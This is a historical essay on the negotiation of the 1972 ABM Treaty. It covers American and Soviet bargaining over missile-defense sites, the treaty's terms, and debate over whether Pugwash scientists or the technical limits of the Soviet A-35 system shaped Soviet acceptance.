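By then the Americans had made an offer they soon regretted. In the spring of 1969 Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system of up to 12 sites. The first two, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and Malmstrom, Montana, were to protect Minuteman silos, and later sites were to defend cities. The Senate tied in its vote on the first two sites in August 1969, and they went ahead only because the vice president broke the tie.

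In January 1970 Nixon asked for a review of a missile defense site to protect Washington, D.C. Walter Slocombe, a member of Kissinger's staff, saw advantages in the site. It would match the Soviet defense of Moscow and could stop a small attack. In a large attack, it might give the president more time to issue orders and move to safety. But Congress might refuse to pay for it, and it would leave the more populated areas to the north uncovered. Others in the government doubted that the extra time was real and saw little military use for an expensive site.

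When the talks moved to Vienna in April, the American proposals nevertheless included a capital-only defense, which would have let the Soviet Union protect only Moscow and the United States only Washington. The Soviet Union would have kept the system it was building. The United States would have had to abandon Grand Forks and Malmstrom, the sites it was funding, in exchange for the right to build a system that the administration had not yet asked Congress to fund.

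The White House most likely made this odd offer expecting Moscow to refuse it. If Soviet leaders wanted a wider defense against China, as Nixon believed, they would turn down a system confined to Moscow. The administration could then tell Congress that it had tried to limit ABM systems and needed more Safeguard sites. This is Burr's inference, and he calls the origins of the offer murky. The offer may also have been a mistake. In August 1971 Kissinger told Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, that he often made mistakes but usually knew why afterward, and that he could not understand how the United States had come to accept capital-only defense.

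Whatever the reason, the Soviet delegation did not refuse. By April 28 it had shown enough interest for Laird to write to Kissinger about the danger of a leak. Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet position was still somewhat equivocal, but they feared that news of it could have a "serious impact on the Safeguard debate in Congress." Senators already reluctant to pay for a dozen sites were unlikely to vote for them if they knew Moscow would accept a limit of one.

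Sonnenfeldt saw no need to answer Laird's memorandum. He told Kissinger that Philip Farley, Smith's deputy, had no plans to brief Congress and would check with the White House before he did. Sonnenfeldt also expected the Soviets to "get out of their position before long."

He was wrong about this. On August 4 the Americans presented a comprehensive proposal that would have limited each side to 1,900 ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. On defense, it offered a choice between protecting only the capitals and banning ABM systems altogether. That month Moscow strongly reaffirmed that it wanted capital-only defense. The Soviet position also eventually leaked.

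The Soviet answer is important evidence, but it was easy to give in one respect, because Moscow could accept the American offer without dismantling any launchers. It did have to give up any plan to defend the rest of the country, including the cities nearest China, and Kosygin had told the British in 1967 that a perfect defense for everyone would bring peace.

### Stalemate and the back channel

Both governments apparently agreed on defense, but the talks got stuck on offense. The dispute was largely about what American officials called forward-based systems, the nuclear-armed aircraft that the United States kept in and around Europe. The Soviets wanted to count them because they could reach Soviet territory. Washington refused because the aircraft were part of its commitment to its allies, and pointed out that the Soviets did not want to count their own medium-range missiles aimed at Western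 Europe. In minutes from December 1970 that the CIA has released, Kissinger recalled that the Soviets had first asked the Americans to take the forward-based systems into account, then asked for compensation, and now wanted limits on them as well.

In response, Moscow began to press for an agreement on ABM systems alone, while Washington insisted on including offensive weapons. This reversed their positions of 1967, when Kosygin had complained that the Americans wanted to stop only defenses.

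The change makes sense given what each country was building. In 1967 a ban on defenses alone would have favored the United States. By the end of 1970 the Soviet Union was quickly building ICBMs and missile submarines while the United States was adding neither. A ban on defenses alone would then have eliminated the American Safeguard system while letting the Soviet Union keep building missiles. Each side seems to have favored a package when the other was ahead in offense.

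American officials knew that their bargaining position was weak. In January 1971 Sonnenfeldt and a colleague told Kissinger that Congress was "highly unlikely" to fund a defense of cities. They estimated that under the worst threat they projected for 1979, only about ten more Minuteman missiles would survive with four Safeguard sites than with no defense. They still wanted to continue Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and thought that capital-only defense could eventually provide a plausible reason for dropping it.

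Kissinger had meanwhile bypassed the negotiators. In early 1970 he secretly told Dobrynin that the United States might consider a limited agreement, and they began working one out in January 1971. According to Kissinger's record of the terms, published by the State Department, Nixon would make an ABM agreement if the two sides kept working toward offensive limits and froze new starts of land-based missiles until they had a formal agreement. Submarines might need a special provision, which Kissinger left for later. When Dobrynin tried to keep submarine missiles out of the freeze, Kissinger more or less let him, then spent much of the next year trying to get them back in.

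The official delegation knew nothing of this, and on March 26 it formally presented a new American position. The United States would have four sites to protect ICBMs, and the Soviet Union would keep its one site around Moscow. Nixon had ordered the change partly to match his budget request. Smith's team and the Soviets both considered the proposal nonnegotiable. Petr Pleshakov, a deputy minister responsible for radio technology, questioned the Americans sharply but good-naturedly. The Soviets asked why the two sides could not stay with capital-only defense, on which there had been "substantial agreement."

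On April 19, KGB head Yuri Andropov (1971), in *Memorandum from Andropov to Ustinov*, told the party secretary in charge of the defense industry that the capital-only proposal had put Nixon in an awkward position. Nixon could hardly reject a proposal so close to the Americans' own, but he could not easily accept it either, having persuaded Congress with great difficulty that Safeguard would protect the country against a Soviet first strike. Andropov expected the Americans to propose that they keep Safeguard while the Soviets kept only Moscow's defenses, which Smith's team had already done three weeks earlier. He also reported that Kissinger, in the private channel, had treated an ABM agreement combined with an offensive freeze as the basic option.

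In early May Semenov suggested to Smith that they conclude an ABM agreement first and a freeze afterward. Kissinger was furious. On May 11 he told Dobrynin by telephone that Nixon would take this "as a personal affront" and accused Dobrynin of lying about keeping their talks confidential. Dobrynin said that the delegation had only been sounding out the Americans. Burr thinks that Kissinger cared mainly about Nixon getting the credit, which seems fair, but Kissinger also used the quarrel to settle the remaining terms in his favor. The two sides would negotiate the ABM agreement and the freeze at the same time, and Moscow would no longer treat capital-only defense as the agreed outcome.

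Nixon announced the understanding on May 20, 1971. Soon afterward, according to *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*, the Soviet delegates in Vienna were "perplexed" that the American delegates seemed to know so little about it. The leaders of the Soviet delegation, including Timerbaev, had all known about the private talks. They said that the ABM agreement would be a separate treaty, and that the permitted level had to be equal and could not be zero.

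### How many sites

It took another year to agree on the number and kind of sites. The main proposals were these:

| Date | Proposed by | Permitted sites |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Each side's capital only |
| August 1970 | United States | Each side's capital only, or none at all |
| March 1971 | United States | Four missile fields for the United States, Moscow for the Soviet Union |
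| July 1971 | United States | Each side chooses its capital or three missile fields |
| August 1971 | United States | Each side chooses its capital or two missile fields |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Each side's capital and one missile field |
| April 1972 | Soviet Union | Each side's capital, with one missile field for the United States and two for the Soviet Union |
| May 1972 | Treaty | Each side's capital and one missile field |

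The July and August 1971 proposals would have given only the Americans more than one site, despite appearing equal, because the Soviets had already chosen Moscow as their site. Kissinger admitted to Brown in August 1971 that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He wanted them because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on the Soviets. The Soviets asked for two missile fields in April 1972 because each of their fields contained fewer launchers than an American one.

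The two delegations took a ski trip to Lapland in April 1972, and some of their members worked out the terms on the flight back to Helsinki. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, suggested to Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov of the Soviet delegation, as his personal view, that each side defend its capital and one missile field. They also thought that about 100 interceptors per site would be appropriate. A few days later Kissinger secretly visited Moscow, where Brezhnev read him these terms as a reply to an American proposal. Kissinger, who had not known about them, called Garthoff "an adviser to your delegation" and accepted.

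After a year of bargaining, the two sides had returned to the Soviet proposal of September 1971. The Americans had ended up with a looser limit on defenses than the one Moscow had accepted in 1970.

A second dispute concerned weapons that did not exist yet, such as lasers. In August 1971 Nixon instructed Smith's delegation to seek a ban on deploying ABM systems that used anything other than interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Shchukin, the Soviet delegate and academician who had once asked Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defense, objected at a meeting on November 30 that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown." But at the same meeting he proposed that the treaty explicitly rule out a defense of "the territory of the country."

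Smith told Kissinger that this proposal was evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. His delegation thought the Soviets might be offering a broad principle to avoid specific limits on radars and future systems. Both explanations could be true, and the Americans accepted the principle while continuing to ask for the details. By February 1972 the Soviets had agreed to a statement on future systems as well.

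Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, while parts of it were still being retyped. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors. Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that the summit went ahead anyway.

### The terms of the treaty

Each side agreed not to build an ABM system to defend its whole territory, or any single region except at the two permitted sites. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometers. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, because the Americans worried that the Soviets might otherwise combine a defense of missile fields with the one around Moscow.

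These limits were very low. Even if all 200 permitted Soviet interceptors had been in range and each had destroyed one warhead, they would have stopped less than 3 percent of the missile warheads McNamara had projected for the United States in 1976.

The limits on radars mattered as much as the limits on interceptors, because a country that already had powerful radars all over its territory could break out of the treaty by adding interceptors later. Phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, were the hardest to limit because governments also used them to track satellites and watch missile tests. The Americans wanted to cap those outside the ABM sites at 3 million watt-meters squared, a measure that combines a radar's power with the size of its antenna. The Soviets tried in May to raise the cap to 50 million but gave in just before the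 summit. The treaty allowed each side to build new early warning radars only on the edges of its territory, facing outward.

Several other articles closed ways around the limits. Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Interceptors could carry only one independently guided warhead, and launchers could not reload rapidly. Neither side could give its antiaircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles, a ban that dealt with the kind of suspicion the Tallinn system had raised in the 1960s. Neither could transfer ABM systems to other countries. If new systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two governments would discuss limits on them. Each side could keep up to 15 launchers at its test ranges.

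Neither side had inspectors on the other's soil. Dobrynin had told Smith in early 1970 that his government very strongly opposed on-site inspection in a first agreement. Each country therefore checked on the other with its own satellites and sensors, which the treaty calls "national technical means of verification." Both promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately conceal anything from them. This method suited missile defenses fairly well because launch sites are fixed and large radars are hard to hide. A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both countries, would handle questions about compliance.

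The treaty entered into force on October 3, 1972, after the Senate approved it 88 to 2. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests.

Neither country wanted its second site very much. Congress would not pay for a defense of Washington, and the Soviets were not interested in defending a missile field. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut the limit to one site each, as low as it would have been under capital-only defense. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, though each could switch once to the other kind of site. The American site has been inactive since 1976.

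### The Interim Agreement and the package

The Interim Agreement, the second document Nixon and Brezhnev signed on May 26, froze certain offensive weapons for five years. Neither side could start building new ICBM launchers, and the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, had its own limit. The Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 missiles if it retired older missiles as it approached that number. The United States had 41 submarines with 656 missiles and could add about three more submarines if it retired its old Titan ICBMs.

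*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office wrote to help officials answer critics, defended these unequal numbers by comparing them with what would happen without an agreement. The Soviets were building eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, while the next American submarine would not be ready before 1978. The United States had no plans for more ICBMs either, so the freeze stopped Soviet programs but no American ones.

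This defense overstated how much the freeze limited the Soviets. Without an agreement, they could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles in five years, not much more than the 950 the freeze allowed. Kissinger's office also conceded that the Soviets might not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway.

The larger gap was in the weapons the agreement left out. It did not cover bombers, of which the United States had about 450 and the Soviet Union about 190, or the American aircraft in Europe, which the Soviets had tried for two years to include. Above all, it did not limit MIRVs. Minuteman III would soon raise the number of warheads on American ICBMs from about 1,100 to 2,100 without adding launchers. The Americans had offered limits on MIRV testing and deployment, which they thought they could verify, but these would have kept the Soviets from catching up. The Soviets wanted to limit production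 and deployment but refused the inspections that a production limit would have required.

The two sides negotiated the two agreements together, and the Interim Agreement could take effect only along with the ABM Treaty, so the package position was met in form.

In substance, Moscow got only part of it. Kosygin's objection at Glassboro still applied, because the Interim Agreement allowed both countries to add warheads and improve their missiles. The agreement also ran for only five years, while the limits on defense had no end date. By this time the Americans, rather than the Soviets, were uncomfortable with the imbalance. On May 9 Smith had formally stated that the United States might withdraw from the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on more complete offensive limits within five years.

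## The view that Soviet leaders were persuaded by argument

At SALT, Soviet officials used an argument that Kosygin had rejected in London and again at Glassboro. The simplest explanation is that Americans had persuaded them. Since 1964, American scientists had been making the case against missile defense to their Soviet colleagues, and American officials had been making it to Soviet diplomats. Several participants in these conversations later said that they had changed Soviet policy.

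### The argument about a crisis

The scientists agreed with McNamara that missile defenses would lead the other side to build more missiles. They also argued that defenses would make war more likely in a crisis. Rani calls these two claims together the strategic stability argument in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of the scientists' influence.

The claim about crises is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defense that can destroy 300. If one country fires everything at the other's cities, 700 warheads get through, so the defense looks almost useless. But suppose the attacker aims at the other side's missiles instead and destroys 700 warheads before they can leave the ground. The victim has 300 left to retaliate with, and the attacker's defense can stop all of them, at least on paper. Each country would then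 be much safer if it struck first, and each would know that the other had the same incentive. Without defenses, all 300 surviving warheads would arrive, and striking first would be suicidal. (The incentive also shrinks if most of the victim's missiles survive, for instance because they are on submarines.)

Soviet strategists probably found this reasoning strange. According to Rani, the Soviet military in the early 1960s still wanted to be able to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. An officer with such a plan might well have taken the argument about crises as a reason to build a defense.

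### The meeting in India

The proposal for an agreement started partly as a joke. Jack Ruina, who ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s, told the story in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (1986). Around 1961 or 1962, he heard Wiesner, then President Kennedy's science adviser, ask why the Americans didn't just tell the Soviets not to build missile defenses, so that the United States wouldn't have to build any either.

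Ruina and one or two colleagues wrote a four-page paper on the idea. His boss, Harold Brown, was a little intrigued but didn't think it would succeed. Another senior official, Roswell Gilpatric, liked it, but nothing had come of it by the time Ruina left the government in the summer of 1963. Ruina had in mind a tacit understanding, because a treaty seemed too remote. Even officials who opposed an American ABM system mostly thought an agreement was inconceivable. The Soviets were boasting about their own system, and it was hard to see why they would give up an apparent lead.

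In January 1964 Ruina went to a Pugwash conference in India with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Carl Kaysen, who had recently left the White House staff. Ruina explained to the Soviet delegation why missile defenses would be expensive and dangerous. He recalled that the argument sounded so unreal to the Soviets that they blamed the interpreter and asked for it in writing. He wrote it down that night, and Gell-Mann helped him finish it in the morning. After reading it, the Soviets said that the logic was strange but intriguing, and that it made no sense politically.

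Gell-Mann remembered a harsher answer in his filmed recollections for Web of Stories. He said most of the Soviet scientists were afraid to open their mouths, and their leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, called the proposal "completely crazy." A few months later, Millionshchikov sat down at Gell-Mann's table in the cafeteria at Dubna, a Soviet physics center. He reminded Gell-Mann of the conversation, said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and went back to Moscow. Gell-Mann thought Millionshchikov had made the trip only to deliver this message.

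The two men disagree about how rude the first answer was, but both describe a rejection that softened. Rani finds that Millionshchikov grew more sympathetic during 1964, and that two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings held in between. This is the best evidence that an American argument changed the mind of an important Soviet scientist. But "not so crazy" is well short of agreement, and Millionshchikov may have been passing on someone else's reaction as well as his own.

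Ruina said that the meeting in India took place long before the American government got involved, but he was probably wrong, because McNamara and Foster made their appeal to Dobrynin on January 16, 1964, the same month as the meeting. The Soviets therefore heard much the same proposal from scientists and officials at almost the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

### The Doty group

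Pugwash conferences were poorly suited to changing anyone's mind. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996), a study of Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, concludes that the scientists needed smaller meetings to have much effect on policy. Participants in the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow had suggested a joint American and Soviet study group. It was often called the Doty group after Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975.

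Ruina recalled that the group met about once a year, with Millionshchikov leading the Soviets, and that missile defense was always high on the agenda. The Soviets kept turning down the American proposal, but they never refused to discuss it. The Americans reported what they heard to their own government.

Rani gives several reasons why these meetings could persuade Soviet scientists when American articles could not. Soviet scientists could read the American debate on missile defense, but the articles mostly discussed what was good for the United States. At a meeting, an American could explain why a limit might also be good for the Soviet Union. The Soviets had come to know some of these Americans well and were more likely to trust their sincerity than an American official's. If the argument failed one year, the Americans could try again the next.

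By 1966 or 1967 the Americans thought they were making progress. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet program on nuclear fusion, included ABM systems among the dangerous new weapons he described in a talk at a large meeting. Ruina took this as a sign that the American argument was having an effect. But he also called Artsimovich unusually independent for a Soviet scientist, so the talk is weak evidence of what other Soviets believed. At a 1967 conference, according to Rani, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABM systems and a military official from the same delegation opposed them. Their disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders in Moscow.

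Jeremy Stone, later president of the Federation of American Scientists, also traveled to Moscow in these years to make the case against ABM systems.

The group's most important meeting on the subject was probably the one in Moscow in December 1967, six months after Glassboro. Ruina remembered the Soviets saying several times that the American message was getting through, and he considered this the first sign that it had reached the highest political level. The National Security Archive has published a record that appears to come from this meeting. The Americans included Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The Soviets included Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and Shchukin, the academician who had asked Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defense. Several more Soviets sat in the back row, some only part of the time, and did not join the discussion. The American agenda opened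 with new technologies that could destabilize the strategic balance.

Shchukin's presence is perhaps more interesting than the hosts' encouraging remarks, because the Americans could now argue with him in person. Four years later, at SALT, he proposed that the treaty rule out a defense of the whole country, as one would expect if the argument had persuaded him. But he was speaking for his government at SALT, and he may have still privately held his old opinion.

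### Who could reach the leadership

The scientists who changed their minds still had to persuade the few people who made Soviet policy. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government and so contributed to the ABM Treaty. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994), Joseph Rotblat, a co-founder of Pugwash, called Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure".

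Both physicists had standing. Rani reports that Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal or institutional ties to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of the government's arms control commission, and that some of their superiors were also close to the leadership. At least once, the president of the Academy of Sciences argued at an important meeting on offensive weapons that Soviet forces should concentrate on deterrence. The leaders could also learn about the discussions from officials who attended them, and perhaps from a KGB agent who took part in Pugwash.

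Rani finds very little evidence, however, that any of the Pugwash scientists appealed directly to the leaders about ABM systems. This is only weak evidence against the view that they did, because Soviet policymaking was secret and few records of the advice leaders received have become public. Still, a direct appeal is the most important step in the story, and it is mostly inferred from who knew whom.

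The one direct appeal came from Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who was outside Pugwash. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote to the party leadership, urging it to accept the American proposal for a joint moratorium on ABM systems and asking for permission to publish an article on the subject. The leadership did not let him publish it, and there is no sign that the letter changed anyone's mind. Few Soviet scientists had done more for the country's nuclear forces, so even great prestige was apparently not enough to persuade the leadership that summer.

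Sakharov's letter also makes it less clear how much Pugwash mattered. Rani notes that some Soviet opponents of missile defense had reached their position by reading American arguments and thinking the problem through, without attending a conference. These opponents were unusually critical of Soviet policy, however, so the meetings may still have been necessary to persuade more conventional scientists.

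### Inside the Foreign Ministry

According to Timerbaev, the case against missile defense had a route into the government that did not depend on physicists. His superior in the Foreign Ministry, Kirill Novikov, headed its International Organizations Division from 1964 to 1973. Novikov thought an effective defense of the whole country, or even of part of it, was virtually impossible to build, and that trying would only provoke the Americans into adding offensive weapons. This is essentially McNamara's argument, and Novikov was one of the first people in the ministry to take it seriously.

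Novikov told Timerbaev to collect every American appeal for a ban on ABM systems, whether from an official or a scientist at Pugwash. By late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev had what he called a critical mass. Novikov, who was about to go on vacation, asked him to wait for a good moment, tell Gromyko about the appeals, and propose that the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, order the relevant agencies to study the problem and work out a policy.

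Gromyko understood at once and asked for a note to the Central Committee. Timerbaev brought it to him a day or so later, with a draft decree that gave the agencies a three-month deadline. Gromyko signed the note, crossed out the deadline and told Timerbaev to have the page retyped quickly and sent.

The note caused an uproar. Shchukin, who chaired the scientific council of the commission that oversaw the weapons industry, began summoning Timerbaev to the Kremlin. Even so, Dobrynin received his instructions to sound out the Americans in March 1966.

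This is the most detailed account of how American appeals entered the Soviet government, and it contains small facts that people do not usually invent. It also shows how cautious the ministry was. In the note, the ministry asked the agencies only to adopt a policy, without recommending a ban on ABM systems or any other position, and Gromyko removed even the deadline. He may have wanted to avoid a fight with the military that he could lose.

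Timerbaev does not explain how Novikov formed his opinion. The American appeals may have convinced him, or he may just as easily have reached it on his own and then used the appeals to show Gromyko that Washington was serious and that the ministry needed something to say. In that case the Americans gave useful material to an official who already agreed with them, but persuaded nobody. Such an official needed only an occasion to act, whereas someone like Kosygin would have had to change his mind.

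Timerbaev adds that the leadership continued to oppose ABM limits publicly during this period, including at Glassboro. He seems to imply that it was more open to them in private, and Dobrynin's instructions of March 1966 support this. But Kosygin also defended ABM systems at length in private, in his London talks with Wilson and Brown. He told the British that the leaders had not made up their minds, which is more likely than their having privately accepted the American argument.

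### How an idea gets into a closed state

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has done the most to explain why a few scientists and diplomats might have mattered so much. His *Unarmed Forces* covers the Soviet side from Khrushchev to Gorbachev, and *The paradox of state strength* (1995) presents his general argument.

A foreigner who wanted to change Soviet policy had very few ways to begin, because there was no independent press to write for and no legislature to lobby. Even sending a delegation to a conference abroad required a decision near the top. In January 1960 the president of the Academy of Sciences and a colleague wrote to the Central Committee to propose sending one to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva, and the party Secretariat considered the matter four weeks later. But the same centralization helped an idea once it reached the right people, because if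 a handful of leaders accepted it, nobody outside their circle could easily stop them.

In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) contrasts the privileged access that respected scientists had to Soviet leaders with the competition American scientists faced from other groups. In January 1967, for example, five eminent scientists told Johnson in person not to build a heavy defense of cities. But he also had to consider the Joint Chiefs and Congress, and by September his government had announced Sentinel.

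The paradox in the title of the 1995 article is that Soviet political reform made this kind of influence harder to exert. After 1989, foreign activists and their Soviet allies could argue for whatever they liked, but they had less success getting the government to adopt it.

The article tests this theory on nuclear testing and strategic defense in the 1980s, where the evidence is much better than for 1972. By then Evgeny Velikhov had succeeded Artsimovich as head of the fusion program and Millionshchikov at the Academy. In 1983 he organized a committee of Soviet scientists to argue against President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. According to von Hippel, who worked with Velikhov, the committee had almost no effect on the American debate but helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev not to build a matching Soviet system. Sakharov was also finally heard in early 1987, when he argued publicly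 that Reagan's program would never have much military value and should not delay cuts in nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*.

The theory explains why it matters so much whether Soviet leaders accept an idea, but it doesn't explain when they accept one. The Soviet state was centralized both times Sakharov appealed to it, yet it adopted his advice in two weeks in 1987 and took no visible action in 1967. Gorbachev was looking for new policies, while the collective leadership of 1967 had trouble agreeing on any.

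The theory fits the ABM talks only in part. Moscow did not act very decisively in agreeing to negotiate, taking more than two years after Dobrynin's first inquiry. But when the Americans offered capital-only defense in April 1970, the Soviets showed interest within weeks and held to that position while Washington changed its own several times.

Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, describes the American arms control experts of the late 1950s and 1960s as an "epistemic community," a network of specialists with recognized competence and a claim to authority on a policy question. In his account, these experts developed the argument that mutual deterrence was safer than missile defense. The American government then adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty.

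This community was small. Evangelista lists Doty, Wiesner and the economist Thomas Schelling among the participants in a seminar on arms control at Harvard and MIT in about 1960, along with Kissinger, Rostow and McGeorge Bundy, who between them ran the White House's national security staff from 1961 to 1975. If Adler is right, it matters little whether Soviet leaders heard the argument from Ruina through Millionshchikov or from McNamara at lunch, because both Americans drew on the same ideas.

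Adler's account fits McNamara's years better than Nixon's. Kissinger had attended the seminar, but as a negotiator he asked for extra missile defense sites while admitting that he had no military reason for them. In 1970 and 1971 the Soviets were often closer to the experts' position than the White House was. If Soviet leaders learned from Americans to distrust missile defense, they must have learned it mainly from McNamara and the scientists rather than from the Nixon administration.

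### Testimony and its limits

Kubbig makes the strongest claim for the scientists, that they brought about "a radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position on ABM systems. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, are more cautious. They write that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly, but that its achievements are hard to assess because it worked informally and many of the relevant records remain classified. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, also notes that the conferences are hard to research because they were private.

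Much of the surviving evidence comes from the memories of participants, who tend to think that their efforts mattered and who also make mistakes. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann dates the Glassboro summit to 1965, which makes the scientists' idea seem to have reached McNamara and Kosygin much faster than it did. Timerbaev writes that the United States never built Safeguard, although Grand Forks was a Safeguard site. Neither error changes the main account, but both men were recalling events from decades earlier and already knew the outcome.

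The accounts are also less independent than they look. Kraft and colleagues describe *Unarmed Forces* as the only in-depth study of the Soviet Pugwash group in its international setting, and Rani relies on it for much of the evidence. Evangelista interviewed Doty, Ruina, Rotblat and Stone for the book. Von Hippel cites a 1984 footnote by Garthoff, a former member of the American SALT delegation, for his statement about Artsimovich and Millionshchikov. The same claim in five places may therefore come from only a few people, most of them American.

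The best reply is a Soviet draft memorandum of September 24, 1972, on the first fifteen years of Pugwash, which Evangelista found in Millionshchikov's papers in the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Millionshchikov wrote that governments had later examined several proposals discussed at the conferences and used them in drafting agreements, including the ABM Treaty. He thought the meetings were important because experts could discuss problems there and then unofficially inform the government bodies responsible for them.

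Millionshchikov wrote this only four months after the signing, for Soviet rather than American readers. It confirms that he saw himself as a link between the conferences and the government. But he was reporting to the Academy's governing body on a project he had helped to lead, so he had reason to make it look successful. He also credited Pugwash with contributing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the SALT agreement on offensive weapons. Because his list includes nearly every recent arms control agreement, it is weak evidence that Pugwash influenced any one of them. The memorandum, at least as Evangelista presents it, also does not identify a leader whom Millionshchikov persuaded or a decision that changed as a result.

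Supporters of this view could also reply by citing what Soviet negotiators said at SALT. Semenov was calling missile defenses destabilizing by the end of 1969, which is odd if nobody had persuaded the leadership. But, as Rani points out, negotiators may adopt the other side's vocabulary simply because it makes an agreement easier to reach. The Soviets had listened to Americans explain strategic stability for almost six years and knew what Americans wanted to hear.

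Even if the leaders did accept the argument, they might have done so without the scientists. McNamara, Foster, Thompson and later Smith's delegation were all making it too, and Rani concedes that the leaders would have heard it from American officials anyway. But Dobrynin had complained that Soviet diplomats could not dispute the military's technical arguments. If the scientists made a difference, it was probably because academicians could dispute those arguments on behalf of the supporters of an agreement.

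Rani thinks it about equally likely that the Soviet leaders needed persuading and that they did not. Their technical advisers may all have become pessimistic about missile defense. In that case the leaders would have given up little by signing a treaty, and would have signed whatever they thought about stability. Evangelista favors the other possibility, that there was still enough misplaced optimism about the technology for the scientists' argument to be decisive. Rani still calls Pugwash a major success for unofficial diplomacy, which seems slightly generous. If the chance that the leaders needed the argument is about one half, the chance that they needed to hear it from Pugwash scientists must be somewhat lower, since they could have heard it from others.

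## The view that the technology decided the matter

On this view, Soviet leaders gave up on defending the whole country against missiles because their engineers could not build such a defense, as the system around Moscow had shown. If their technical advisers had already lost faith in missile defense, the leaders did not need Americans to talk them out of it. The argument about stability would then have been only a respectable way for diplomats to explain a decision already made for technical reasons.

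The Soviet Union did retreat in this way. The CIA (1965) expected it to defend its major urban and industrial areas, perhaps 20 to 30 of them by 1975. By 1972 it had defenses for only one city, with half the launchers it originally planned.

### How the A-35 worked

Soviet work on missile defense began with an appeal from seven marshals to the party leadership. When a technical council discussed the appeal in September 1953, some scientists, including the radar designer Alexander Mints, called the task impossible. Grigory Kisunko, later the chief designer, brought calculations suggesting how it could be done. Nikolai Ostapenko, who took the minutes and later became one of Kisunko's deputies, gave this account to Malashevich in an interview from about 2003, *Исповедь Главного конструктора* ("Confession of a Chief Designer"). Ostapenko was fiercely loyal to Kisunko, so his judgments of Kisunko's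 rivals call for some caution.

The engineers first built a test version, System A, near Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan. Its interceptor carried an ordinary explosive charge that threw out fragments, so it had to pass within 50 to 75 meters of the warhead. The designers did not trust a single radar to guide it that closely, so they used three in different places and had a computer combine the readings. On March 4, 1961, after a long run of failures, System A destroyed the warhead of an R-12 missile in flight. Ostapenko notes with some pride that the United States did not destroy a missile warhead in flight without a nuclear explosive until 1984.

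The A-35 used nuclear warheads instead. A nuclear explosion can destroy a target from much farther away, so the guidance could be less precise. Tests in 1961 confirmed that one guidance radar per interceptor was enough, and the designers dropped the three-radar method.

In an attack, four large Dunai radars would detect the incoming missiles at long range. A central command post would calculate their paths and assign them to eight firing complexes, which formed a circle around Moscow with a radius of more than 80 kilometers. Each complex had one radar to follow the target, two to guide interceptors, and eight launchers. The interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, would explode near the warhead above the atmosphere with a force of several megatons.

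The Defense Ministry's 1959 requirements were for this system to stop eight Titan II and Minuteman II missiles. Each missile counted as two objects, the warhead and the empty rocket body flying with it. The design seems to follow from these requirements, since eight complexes guiding two interceptors each could deal with eight pairs of objects. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) considers six to eight missiles a plausible threat for 1959. By 1967, however, the United States had about a thousand ICBMs.

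### How an attacker could defeat it

An attacker can saturate a defense by sending more objects at once than its radars and computers can handle. If the A-35 could guide only 16 interceptors at a time, two for each incoming missile, it could not have engaged a ninth missile arriving with the first eight until a guidance radar became free.

An attacker can also exhaust a defense by sending more objects than it has interceptors. *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, an American intelligence estimate from late 1972 since published by the Office of the Historian, reported that the Moscow system had 64 launchers and could not reload them quickly. It judged that the system could probably be effective against about 45 objects if it used shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender fires one interceptor at each object, checks the result, and fires again at whatever is left.

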